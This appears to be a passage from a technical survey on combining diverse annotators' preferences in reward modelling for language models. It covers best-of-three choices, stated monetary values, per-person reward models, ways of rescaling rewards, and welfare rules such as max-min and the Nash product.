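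The method is more practical with three types of user. Shirali and colleagues simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and trained Llama-3-8B on relabelled data from Anthropic's early assistant. The reward model's agreement with average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and for a policy trained without a reward model it rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. They resampled the three simulated choices for each pair until all three agreed, so the comparison does not count the discarded labels. They also prove that with more than three types, no loss that trains the policy directly can use the disagreements and still guarantee reaching the best policy. They suggest instead training a reward model for each type and averaging the results.

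### Two different pairs, or a choice among three

An annotator's labels on different pairs can help as much as repeated labels on the same pair if utilities depend on features the pairs share. Suppose a joke in a eulogy adds 2 to its utility for half the annotators and subtracts 2 for the other half. Drafts with a joke would win half their comparisons against drafts without one, just as they would if nobody cared about jokes. But an annotator who judges two such pairs would choose the joke both times or reject it both times in 79% of cases, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent.

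In their survey, Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis studied this setting with Bradley-Terry choices, and that Ge and three co-authors studied it with noiseless choices. In both cases, a developer cannot tell from one comparison per person which response is better under a more egalitarian rule, but two per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of types under mild conditions. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the developer could then optimise any measure of welfare.

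That conclusion needs a zero point for each person's utility, which comparisons do not supply. The survey's example is a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying one utility from each half favours the first response by 4 to 3. Adding 10 to the second half's utilities for both responses would not change their choices, but the products would become 24 and 33, so the second response would win. A model based on features avoids this by assuming that utility is zero when all the features are zero. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without such an assumption, only weighted sums of utilities give the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the choices.

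Asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal disagreement with one question per person. Suppose half the annotators value drafts A, B and C at 2, −2 and 0, and the other half value them at −2, 2 and 0. Across the whole group, each draft wins half its comparisons with each of the others. Suppose also that the chance of picking a draft is proportional to the exponential of its utility, as in the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model. C usually beats the draft a person dislikes but loses to the one they like, so people pick it as the best of the three only 12% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, they would pick it 33% of the time.

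According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, asking people to pick the best of three options identifies almost everything about such a population. Some developers already collect rankings of several responses, but they often split each ranking into separate pairs before training. They could keep the rankings whole without collecting any more data, though annotators must read more text for each ranking than for a single comparison.

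### Response times

An interface can also record how long each choice takes, with almost no extra work. If people decide faster when they care more, response times can help distinguish preferences that look the same from choices alone. An annotator with d = 5 and another with d = 10 both choose the same response more than 99% of the time, but the second may decide sooner. Halpern and colleagues cite two 2026 papers by Federico Echenique and co-authors that use response times this way, one of them for preferences that differ between people.

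Speed has the same weakness as consistency, because it partly measures how easy a choice is. The wealthy student would reject the Pell Grant paragraph quickly, even with little at stake. Response length, reading speed and interruptions also affect how long a choice takes. A developer could compare each person's times with that person's own average on texts of similar length, but this would also remove any real difference between people in how much they usually care.

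### Asking people what a better answer is worth

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked annotators the most they would pay to get their preferred response instead of the other one. This question separates how much a choice matters from how easy it is to make. Nearly everyone would reject an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the two flaws look alike in choice data, but people would presumably pay much more to avoid the medical advice.

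Five people supplied more than 25,000 such judgements on pairs from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They reported that each judgement took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. The reward model then learns by least squares, where w is the stated sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-,\,w)} \big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - w\big)^2.$$

If Ana would pay $5 for draft A and Ben would pay $20 for draft B, the fitted gap is $7.50 in B's favour, half the difference between the two amounts. Unlike the logistic loss, this loss returns an average.

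Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators put a monetary value on the difference for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on these values selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on the values selected a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 44, compared with 16 for training on choices, with ties counting for both. This is good evidence that the values people state reflect how they trade off one prompt against another.

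Their results from full training are weaker. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the sums favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 51.1% for a model trained on plain choices. Weighting the pairs by the stated sums widened the difference to 56.7% against 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained on plain choices did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4, the model trained on the sums won 5.9% of the time and the other won 3.8%. The paper gives no standard errors.

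### Money as a common unit

None of these experiments tests whether a dollar from one person means the same as a dollar from another. Whitfill and Slocum say they are optimising a single preference, the developer's, rather than combining different people's. But they also describe money as a natural way to calibrate annotators against each other, and a developer who averages the amounts relies on that claim.

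Suppose one extra dollar of spending costs person i an amount m_i of utility. That person would then pay

$$w_i = \frac{u_i(A)-u_i(B)}{m_i}$$

for draft A. Adding up the sums therefore gives Harsanyi's weighted total, with a weight of 1/m_i for each person. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much that person has spent, which is reasonable for small amounts. To compare people, a developer also needs m_i to be equal for everyone. If a dollar means less to the rich, as supporters of redistribution argue, the sums give rich people more weight. Robbins would have replied that no evidence can establish this, but then none can establish that a dollar means the same to everyone either.

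In the original example, Ana prefers A by 1 and Ben prefers B by 4. If a dollar is worth 0.2 to both, Ana offers $5 for A and Ben offers $20 for B. If Ana is richer and a dollar is worth only 0.02 to her, she offers $50, and A wins although B has the higher total utility.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's sums by the standard deviation of that person's answers. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change how it ranks models. But the theorem is about one person's preferences, and dividing two people's sums by different numbers changes how much each of them counts. The table assumes that Ana's utility differences are typically 0.5 in size and Ben's are typically 1, and that each judges 100 pairs.

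| Case | Ana's offer for A | Ben's offer for B | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar is worth the same to both | $5 | $20 | 2 and 4 |
| Ana is richer | $50 | $20 | 2 and 4 |
| Ana is richer, and Ben multiplies all his sums by ten | $50 | $200 | 2 and 4 |
| Ana is richer, and Ben multiplies only this sum by ten | $50 | $200 | 2 and 9.7 |

Division removes the effect of wealth and of exaggeration that is the same on every pair. It also removes a real difference. Ben's stakes are usually twice Ana's, and division removes that gap as if it were only a difference in how they use money. As a result, Ben counts for only twice as much as Ana on this pair, although he has four times as much at stake. The unit becomes each person's own typical preference instead of a dollar, much like the convention that sets everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0.

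People can still exaggerate selectively after the division, but only up to a limit. With 100 answers, no single one can count for more than about ten times the person's typical answer, and exaggerating one reduces the weight of all the others. Someone who cares about a single political topic might gladly accept that loss of weight elsewhere.

The annotators stated sums of money but did not pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics for the claim that stated and paid sums do not differ greatly. Even if that is true on average, money works as a common unit only if the difference is similar for each person. Five annotators are too few to check this, and each training pair was judged by only one of them. They also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which discourages unusual answers.

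A fixed budget, which Whitfill and Slocum suggest for future work, would discourage exaggeration. If each annotator had 100 imaginary dollars to divide among 20 pairs, spending more on the eulogy would leave less for everything else, and rich and poor annotators would have the same amount. But someone who cares about most of the pairs would also have the same total as someone who cares about none. And the amount an annotator spent on one pair would depend on which other pairs they saw, so amounts would be hard to compare between annotators who had different prompts.

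## Fitting a model for each annotator and finding a common scale

A developer who has kept the annotator identifiers can fit a reward model for each person instead of one for everybody. Ana's model might predict that she will choose the eulogy with the joke, and Ben's that he will choose the one without it. If the developer can also steer the language model separately for each of them, nobody has to weigh Ana's preference against Ben's. But a developer often needs one set of default answers for everyone, and must then combine the personal rewards, which are rarely on the same scale.

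### The main designs

The simplest design trains a separate reward model on each person's labels. Ben's choices can't distort Ana's model, but they can't improve it either, even where the two agree. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) say in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that this approach usually needs thousands of comparisons per person, far more than the 20 to 30 in HelpSteer3-Preference.

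A developer can pool labels from different people by training one model per group of people, or by describing each person as a mixture of a few typical people. PAL, a method from 2025, builds each person's ideal point from a small set of shared prototypes and gives a response a higher reward the closer it is to that point. Someone who resembles none of the prototypes still gets a poor model.

Variational preference learning infers a person's tastes from their past choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use two networks. The first, called the encoder, reads several comparisons that one person has already made and returns a probability distribution q over a short list of numbers, the latent vector z. The second reads a new response together with a draw of z and returns a reward. Training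 adjusts both networks to predict the same person's other choices:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+,z)-r(y^-,z)\big)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\text{past choices})\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The second term keeps q close to a fixed starting distribution p unless the choices are evidence for a different distribution. For a new person, the developer runs the encoder on a few of that person's answers without retraining anything. When Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of those answers at random, the method still predicted better than a pooled model. When they flipped half, which leaves no information about the person, it did about as well as the pooled model.

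The last design gives everyone the same features and each person their own weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write annotator i's reward as

$$r_i(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot\theta_i.$$

The earlier example with warmth and brevity had the same form, but there the developer knew the features. Here a network learns φ from everybody's labels while training also fits a vector θ_i for each person. PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, and LoRe, which Bose and colleagues published in 2025, both use this formula. LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so with a single feature it cannot represent two people who want opposite things.

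*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights and splits each annotator's vector into a shared part and a personal deviation, θ_i = θ̄ + δ_i. Setting every δ_i to zero leaves an ordinary pooled model, which makes it easy to measure what the personal part adds.

### Fitting one new person

Once the features are fixed, fitting a new person is a small logistic regression. For each choice s, let X_s be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The fit solves

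$$\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_s \log\sigma(X_s\cdot\theta) + \frac{c}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

where c sets the strength of a penalty on long vectors.

Suppose the features are warmth and brevity, and a new annotator, Fay, makes ten choices. In five pairs the drafts differ only by one unit of warmth, and she picks the warmer one four times. In the other five they differ only by one unit of brevity, and she picks the longer one every time. Each pair involves only one feature, so we can solve for the two weights separately. The loss is smallest when the warmth weight θ satisfies 4 − 5σ(θ) = cθ. Without a penalty, the weight on warmth would be log 4, or 1.39, and the weight on brevity would fall without limit, because Fay never chose the shorter draft. With c = 1, her weight vector is (0.68, −1.18), and the model predicts a 38% chance that she chooses a draft one unit warmer and one unit shorter than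 the alternative.

For each question, Shenfeld and colleagues choose the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far, and they report that 10 to 20 answers are enough. In a test with real users, responses tailored to each person beat GPT-4o's default responses in 67% of comparisons. A comparison with default responses can't show how much of that advantage came from knowing the individual.

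### What personal models gain

The largest gains come from tests on simulated users designed to disagree. Poddar and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public data set that scores responses on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One simulated user always preferred the more helpful response and another the more honest one. With two to eight answers from each user, their method predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. With four users, one for each quality in the data, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The researchers had removed pairs on which all the users agreed, so the pooled model had little to learn.

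Barreto and colleagues simulated a more varied population, in which each person likes or dislikes each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. After ten choices from each of 500 new people, their shared-feature model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices as examples in the prompt, did no better than chance. Refitting only the last layer of a pooled reward model to each person barely improved its predictions. Features learnt without annotator identifiers had apparently lost the information that distinguished these people.

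They also derived a bound on how far the training loss can differ from the loss across the whole population. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound does not shrink to zero no matter how many labels each one gives. For a fixed number of labels, it is smallest when every label comes from a different person. A developer who wants to fit personal weights needs several labels per person, but the result is a good reason to recruit 1,000 people for 20 labels each rather than 100 people for 200 each.

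Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three data sets.

| Data | Who judged | Pairs with any disagreement | Agreement with the majority label, by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users with opposed tastes | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 existing reward models in place of people | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 human annotators of Reddit summaries | 49% | 81–87% |

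Accuracy differed between methods by as much as 36% where users strongly disagreed. Separate models came second overall, up to 6% behind the best method, which learns a representation of each person alongside a shared model. On TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with human judgements, nearly all the methods, including the pooled model, performed about equally well. The majority label already matched each of the five annotators more than 80% of the time, so a personal model had little room to improve.

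Average accuracy can hide the people who benefit most from a separate model. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority label only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's preferences badly, a separate model predicted them well, and the best method overall was only partly successful. Dong and colleagues also found that, on the two simulated data sets, training an existing reward model on one user's preferences lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

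Finding a good model for a new user is harder. Giving a new user the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than giving them the pooled model. With only 30 to 300 pairs from the new user, a method trained to adapt to many users came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on 100,000 pairs.

### When personal terms add nothing

A personal model can also be worse than a pooled one. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of reward model on the same data. Their method, VRF, represents each person's tastes as a distribution and gives less weight to uncertain estimates. Each figure in the table is the average of two accuracies, one for people in the training data and one for new people. The PersonalLLM column is for the version with the most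 diverse simulated users.

| Model | PersonalLLM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 90.4% | 60.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 61.8% |

On PersonalLLM, PReF scored 94.4% for people in the training data, 4 points above the pooled model, but 81.1% for new people, 9 points below the pooled model.

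VRF's 1.7-point lead on PRISM does not show that the model learnt anything about individuals, because VRF also uses a different loss and output layer. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's loss with the ordinary one, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model.

Eldagla and colleagues use a more direct test. They predict each person's held-out choices from three vectors: one fitted to that person, one fitted to everybody, and one fitted to another person chosen at random. If the random person's vector predicts the choices as well as the person's own, the model has learnt nothing useful about the individual, even if it beats an older pooled model.

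The test works on simulated people with known tastes. In one run, a person's own vector predicted 91% of their choices and the global vector predicted 52%. Over four runs, people's own vectors were more accurate than strangers' vectors by an average of 40 percentage points. On the real choices in PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference between own and strangers' vectors was about zero. The Community Alignment test included 200 people with a median of 225 labelled pairs each, counting held-out test pairs. The full model was about 67% accurate, and removing every personal deviation changed that by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same without a penalty on the deviations, and among the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

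Fitting new people made predictions slightly worse, although at 5 and 10 choices the difference is about the size of its error margin.

| Choices from each new person | Shared vector only | After fitting the person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

A shortage of labels cannot fully explain this. Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, with half the people on each side, and 15 pairs per person were enough to raise accuracy from 54% to 83%. However, they planted it directly in the numerical representations of the responses, which all came from one existing reward model with fixed parameters. If that model's own training had pooled everyone's labels, it may have lost the features on which real people differ, as happened in Barreto and colleagues' simulation. The results are therefore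 stronger evidence against fitting personal weights on top of a finished reward model than against training the whole network with annotator identifiers.

High published accuracies also need checking for accidental clues in the text. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code left list brackets and quotation marks around rejected responses but not around chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. After they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

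A developer can run the comparison with strangers' vectors before adopting personalisation. The comparison should test how well choices are predicted, because a method such as PEBS can improve the prediction of scores without improving the prediction of choices.

### Why the fitted scales differ

If the personal models pass that test and the developer wants one policy for everyone, the developer can add up the personal rewards. The size of Fay's fitted reward gaps then determines how much she counts, and several things unrelated to her welfare affect that size.

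Her decisiveness is one of them, because we can infer only the product of decisiveness and utility from her choices. The table shows that the penalty and the number of labels also matter, even when the pattern of choices is the same.

| Fay's choices | Penalty c | Warmth | Brevity | Length of her vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.68 | −1.18 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.24 | −2.82 | 3.08 |
| 50, in the same proportions | 1 | 1.13 | −2.29 | 2.55 |

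If Fay supplies 50 labels instead of 10, her vector becomes almost twice as long and her influence on the total almost doubles. Giving each annotator a separate vector therefore doesn't stop those who label more from counting for more. In Eldagla and colleagues' method, the penalty pulls each person's vector towards the shared vector instead of towards zero, so someone with few labels mostly repeats the average view. LoRe requires each person's weights to add up to 1, but this doesn't equalise influence either, because someone whose weight is all on one feature can have much larger reward gaps than someone who splits it between two features that cancel out.

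Poddar and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a single policy that takes z as an input. Different values of z produced rewards of very different sizes, which made the training harder. In their example, the Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish a pair of states with rewards of 100 and 50 from a pair with rewards of 50 and 0, but these differ only by a constant, which wouldn't change how summed rewards rank the states. Gaps of 50 and 5 illustrate the problem better. A gap of 5 already predicts the same choice 99.3% of the time, so a handful of consistent answers fits both gaps almost equally well.

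Their remedy replaces each raw reward with the average probability that the person would prefer the response to others in the data. In the notation used earlier for the Borda score, where D is each response's share of the sample,

$$\tilde r_i(y) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(r_i(y)-r_i(y')\big).$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1. In a simulated maze where users wanted a robot to reach different goals, this method produced more successful policies than using the raw rewards or dividing them by the average or highest reward.

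The remedy suits a policy that serves each person separately, because serving people separately never requires adding one person's rewards to another's. But if a developer averages the new rewards over people, the result is the Borda score of their predicted choices. This score gives the same ranking as an unrestricted pooled fit, so the ranking still changes with the mix of candidate responses.

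### Equal range or equal variance

Two common ways to put people's rewards on the same scale can produce different top-ranked responses. Suppose there are three equally common responses, X, Y and Z. Their fitted rewards are 1, 0 and 0 for 53% of people, and 0, 4 and 2 for the other 47%.

| Method | X | Y | Z | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.53 | 1.88 | 0.94 | Y |
| Equal range | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.24 | X |
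| Equal variance | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.37 | Y |
| Average win probability | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.46 | Y |

Equal-range scaling sets each person's lowest reward to 0 and their highest to 1, so the second group's rewards become 0, 1 and 0.5. X and Y are then one unit apart for everyone, and the larger group's preference wins. Equal-variance scaling subtracts each person's mean and divides by their standard deviation, which is 0.47 in the first group and 1.63 in the second. X and Y are then 2.12 units apart for the first group and 2.45 for the second, which is just enough for Y to win.

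Each method sets a rate, which is the number of points of the first group's reward that one point of the second group's is worth. Y has the higher total if the rate is above 0.28, since 0.53/(0.47 × 4) is 0.28. The raw average uses a rate of 1, equal variance uses 0.29 and equal range uses 0.25. Any rate between one half and two favours Y. But if the second group's rewards are larger only because its members answered more questions or chose more consistently, a rate near 0.25 is quite plausible, and the choice becomes difficult.

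Raw averages are the right choice if the fitted gaps measure how much people care, because they keep the difference between a group with a lot at stake and a group that hardly minds. Both kinds of rescaling remove that difference. But raw averages also keep every effect of decisiveness, penalties and label counts on the gaps.

Equal range is appealing because, as in a vote, it limits each person's influence. Nobody can contribute more than one unit to the difference between two responses, however large their fitted rewards are. But a person's whole scale depends on just two responses, the ones they value most and least. Suppose the developer adds a fourth response, W, which the first group values at −1 and the second at 0. The first group's range doubles, so the gap between X and Y shrinks to half a unit for its members, and Y wins by 0.74 to 0.53 even though nobody's view of X or Y has changed.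 With thousands of candidates, the most extreme predicted reward may well be an error in the model.

Scaling to equal variance uses every response, so one bad estimate has less effect. It also gives everyone the same average squared gap between two randomly drawn responses, which is a reasonable definition of equal influence over many prompts. But the result also depends on which responses are being compared. If the developer removes Z from the example, X and Y are two standard deviations apart for both groups, and X wins. Including Z therefore changes which of the other two wins, although Z never comes first.

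Equal variance also favours people with one concentrated concern. If a student needs the one answer in 100 about the Pell Grant and is indifferent among the rest, the gap between that answer and the others is ten standard deviations. Under equal range, the gap would be one unit, the same as everyone else's gap between best and worst. The larger gap suits the student's situation, but someone with a single trivial dislike would also get a gap that large.

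Some rules combine people's preferred policies, so they don't need a common scale. Max-min training, which protects the worst-off group, needs comparable levels of reward as well as comparable units.

### A common unit from outside

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, instead ask when a group of utility functions could share a unit. In their example, people consume two goods, and each person's utility is the amount of the first good plus a personal function of the second. One more unit of the first good raises everyone's utility by exactly 1, whatever they already have. A utility difference of 3 therefore means the same thing for each of them, the value of three units of that good.

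The general definition replaces the good with any family of changes φ_t to the state of the world, where φ_t adds t units of something. The utilities are comparable if the same family works for everyone:

$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t \quad\text{for every person } i.$$

This restriction matters because two people can rank everything identically and still have no common unit, if one person's utility is a curved function of the other's.

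Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses the comparisons a common unit of utility allows, and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions, must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities. By explaining where the comparability of units comes from, they justify a step that Sen's framework assumed. They also show that if people maximise expected utility and their preferences are varied enough, every sum that a common unit can justify belongs to one small family. This family contains Harsanyi's sum, the sum of utilities rescaled to an equal range, the sum of logarithms of normalised utilities, and simple combinations of these.

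Equal-range scaling and Harsanyi's sum therefore both have respectable foundations, but they can disagree. In the example, equal-range scaling chooses X, while a Harsanyi sum with equal weights on the raw rewards chooses Y. Caradonna and Raines accept that different units can lead to different social rankings, and that choosing between them requires further economic or ethical reasons. They also do not claim that their utilities measure what people feel.

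The theory assumes that outcomes vary continuously in at least two dimensions and that utilities change smoothly with them. Three eulogies don't meet these assumptions, although the representations inside a reward model might. A developer would also need a change that can be added to any response and that raises every annotator's utility by the same amount. Money paid along with the response is the obvious candidate. Defining the value of a dollar as one unit of utility for everybody would make the utilities comparable, but it would favour rich annotators, as stated sums of money do.

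## Choosing an explicit rule for combining people

A developer who has a reward model for each group and some view of how the groups' scales compare still has to decide which answer is best overall. Suppose the language model writes three new eulogies. A is full of jokes, B has one gentle joke and C has none. For 55% of people, the utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0.3. For the other 45%, they are 0, 0.5 and 1. The table gives each draft's score under several rules, with the winning score in bold.

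| Rule | A | B | C | What the rule must compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | **2** | 1 | 0 | Nothing beyond each person's ranking |
| Borda score from rankings | **55%** | 50% | 45% | Nothing beyond each person's ranking |
| Average utility | 0.55 | 0.555 | **0.615** | Differences between people |
| Pooled fit, η = 1 (average win rate) | 49.4% | 49.3% | **51.3%** | Differences, in units of choice noise |
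| Pooled fit, η = 10 (average win rate) | **54.6%** | 49.2% | 46.2% | Differences, in units of choice noise |
| Max-min (lowest utility) | 0 | **0.5** | 0.3 | Levels between people |
| Nash product | 0 | **0.55** | 0.52 | Each person's utility relative to their own zero |

A wins on rankings because 55% of people put it first. C has the highest average utility because the smaller group gains 1 when A is replaced by C, while the larger group loses only 0.7. Max-min scores a draft by its utility to the person it serves worst, which favours the compromise.

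The Nash product multiplies people's utilities, so a draft scores zero if even one person's utility for it is zero. Each person counts once here, so B's score is 0.6^0.55 × 0.5^0.45. If the two groups counted equally regardless of size, B and C would tie, because both products are 0.30. The utilities don't need a common unit, because multiplying one group's utilities by ten raises every draft's score by the same factor. But each person's scale still needs a zero point, as an earlier example showed.

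### Whether max-min is well defined

Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change their choice probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model, so comparisons can't reveal it. But it can change which draft max-min chooses. If the first group's utilities for A, B and C are 0.5 higher, at 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8, the lowest utilities become 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and max-min switches from B to C. The Nash product also switches from B to C. If the second group's utilities are 1 higher instead, max-min chooses A. Any of the three drafts can therefore win under max-min with the same data, whereas average utility chooses C each time.

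*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues for averaging people's utilities. Let f be a rule that combines everyone's utilities for a response into a single value. Shirali and colleagues require f to rank the responses in the same order for every set of utilities that fits the choices. Adding a constant to any person's utilities must therefore leave the order unchanged, so whether f ranks one response above another can depend only on how much each person gains or loses between the two. If f is also continuous or monotonic, they conclude, it must be a weighted sum. Strictly, f could also be an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its cube, but the ranking would be the same. They choose equal weights because counting people unequally would need a strong justification.

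Defenders of max-min can reply that this shows a gap in the data but doesn't weaken the ethical case for the rule. If the worst-off person matters most, the developer should collect evidence about levels, for example by asking people whether they find each draft acceptable.

They can also measure each person's gain from a reference point, which removes the constants. If the starting model writes the three drafts equally often, its output is worth 0.63 on average to the first group and 0.5 to the second. The smallest gain is then −0.5 for A, −0.03 for B and −0.33 for C, so B wins, whatever constants the developer adds. The theorem doesn't apply to this version because the value of one response depends on people's utilities for the others. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda score falls outside their result for the same reason. But the reference point affects the outcome. If the starting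 model writes A 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, A wins, because the first group would lose the most from any change.

Average utility fails a slightly stricter version of the same test. Shirali and colleagues assume that one curve links utility to choice for every type of user. If decisiveness can differ between types, multiplying the first group's utilities by 1.2 and dividing its η by 1.2 would leave everyone's choices unchanged. The averages would then be 0.66 for A and 0.648 for C, so A would win. The only weighted sums that keep the same ranking under all such changes are those that follow a single type of user and ignore everybody else. A developer who prefers the average to max-min on these grounds is assuming equal decisiveness, which the comparisons cannot confirm either.

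### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply max-min when nobody has labelled the groups. They use expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which group's reward model best explains the choices and refitting those models. The policy then maximises the lowest expected reward among the K groups:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

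They tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, and on the larger Tulu2-7B, and report that it worked well when preferences were diverse. *MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing objectives makes max-min training unstable, and that using several reward models with reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation. It proposes a way to combine policies after training that takes less computation.

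The arbitrary constants are a problem here too. A group whose fitted rewards happen to be low on every response will always have the lowest reward, and training will optimize for that group alone. The developer therefore has to set the constants before training, for instance by subtracting each group's average reward under the starting model.

Group size has no effect on the objective, so B would win in the example even if the second group were only 1% of the population. Max-min is meant to provide this protection, but it also means a small cluster of careless annotators could control the policy. The rule protects groups rather than individuals, so someone whose tastes differ from the rest of their cluster can still do very badly.

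A policy can also mix responses, which changes the answer in the example. Writing A 41% of the time and C 59% of the time gives both groups an expected utility of 0.59, higher than the 0.5 that B guarantees. A mixture with 43% A gives both groups a higher expected utility than B does. A developer may still prefer B, because under that mixture 43% of the second group's members would receive a draft that is worth nothing to them. To compare such mixtures, max-min needs utility differences to be comparable as well as levels.

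### Welfare functions over known parties

If the developer knows which group supplied each label, the rule can become an explicit setting. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, call each group or person a party and write V_m for the policy's expected value to party m. For M parties, they use the family

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \le 1.$$

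This becomes the average at α = 1, the Nash product as α approaches 0, and max-min as α goes to negative infinity. In the eulogy example with people weighted equally, the winner changes from C to B when α falls below about 0.39. A developer can check how far α must move before the winner changes, without having to choose one of the three named rules.

Their method first fits all the parties' rewards together, using shared features with separate weights for each party, like some of the personal models in the previous section. It then builds a confidence set around each party's estimated weights, containing the weights that are plausible given the labels. It scores every candidate policy by its welfare under the least favourable plausible weights and chooses the policy with the highest score. A policy therefore gets less credit for pleasing a party if that party's labels provide little information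 about the features involved.

The Nash version requires positive values, so Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every party's reward. They note that the constant does not affect predicted comparisons but can change which policy wins. In the eulogy example, adding 0.4 to everyone's utilities changes the response with the highest Nash product from B to C. With a large enough constant, the Nash product ranks responses in the same order as the average. Developers who report a Nash objective should therefore report the constant. The guarantees also assume that the parties are known and fixed, that their weights come from outside the method, and that annotators answer honestly.

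### Majority rule with a restricted reward model

Ranking responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win avoids comparing people's utilities, but a reward model with shared parameters may not be able to produce that ranking. Suppose length is the only feature, and responses A, B and C are short, medium and long. A reward that is linear in length can never rank B first, even if majorities prefer B to both A and C.

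*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a rule that Ge, Micha and their co-authors designed for this situation, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule takes the response with the highest Copeland score and checks whether any set of reward parameters would rank it first. If none would, it tries the next response. It fills second place in the same way, using only parameters that keep first place fixed, and continues down the list. It breaks ties by comparing the sizes of the majorities, and it never ranks a response above another that everyone prefers. Each check is a linear feasibility problem, and for m responses the number of checks grows no faster than m².

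The rule has four guarantees. It respects unanimous preferences, which the ordinary fit with shared parameters may not. It returns the majority's ranking whenever the parameters can express it. It puts a response first if most people do and the parameters allow it. A winning response still wins if it rises in someone's ranking. In the earlier example about typos, the first guarantee would have forced the reward for a typo below zero.

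The rule does fail a condition called separability, which requires that if two sets of annotators separately lead to the same ranking, their combined data does too. A linear version of Kemeny's rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements, satisfies separability, but no longer does once the developer adds the unanimity condition.

The rule works from rankings of a fixed list of candidates, whereas real preference data contain a few comparisons per prompt. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that accepts partial preferences and majority cycles. The algorithm violated unanimity and majority agreement less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model did, but it is not guaranteed to satisfy both, and computing it efficiently for large numbers of responses remains an open problem. Both methods also focus on the order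 of the rewards. With a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between rewards also matters, and a ranking alone does not determine it.

### Ranking whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) keep each person's reward function but discard its scale. They represent each possible policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Together, these points form a geometric shape. A policy's rank for one person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes less. Multiplying someone's rewards by ten, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any ranks.

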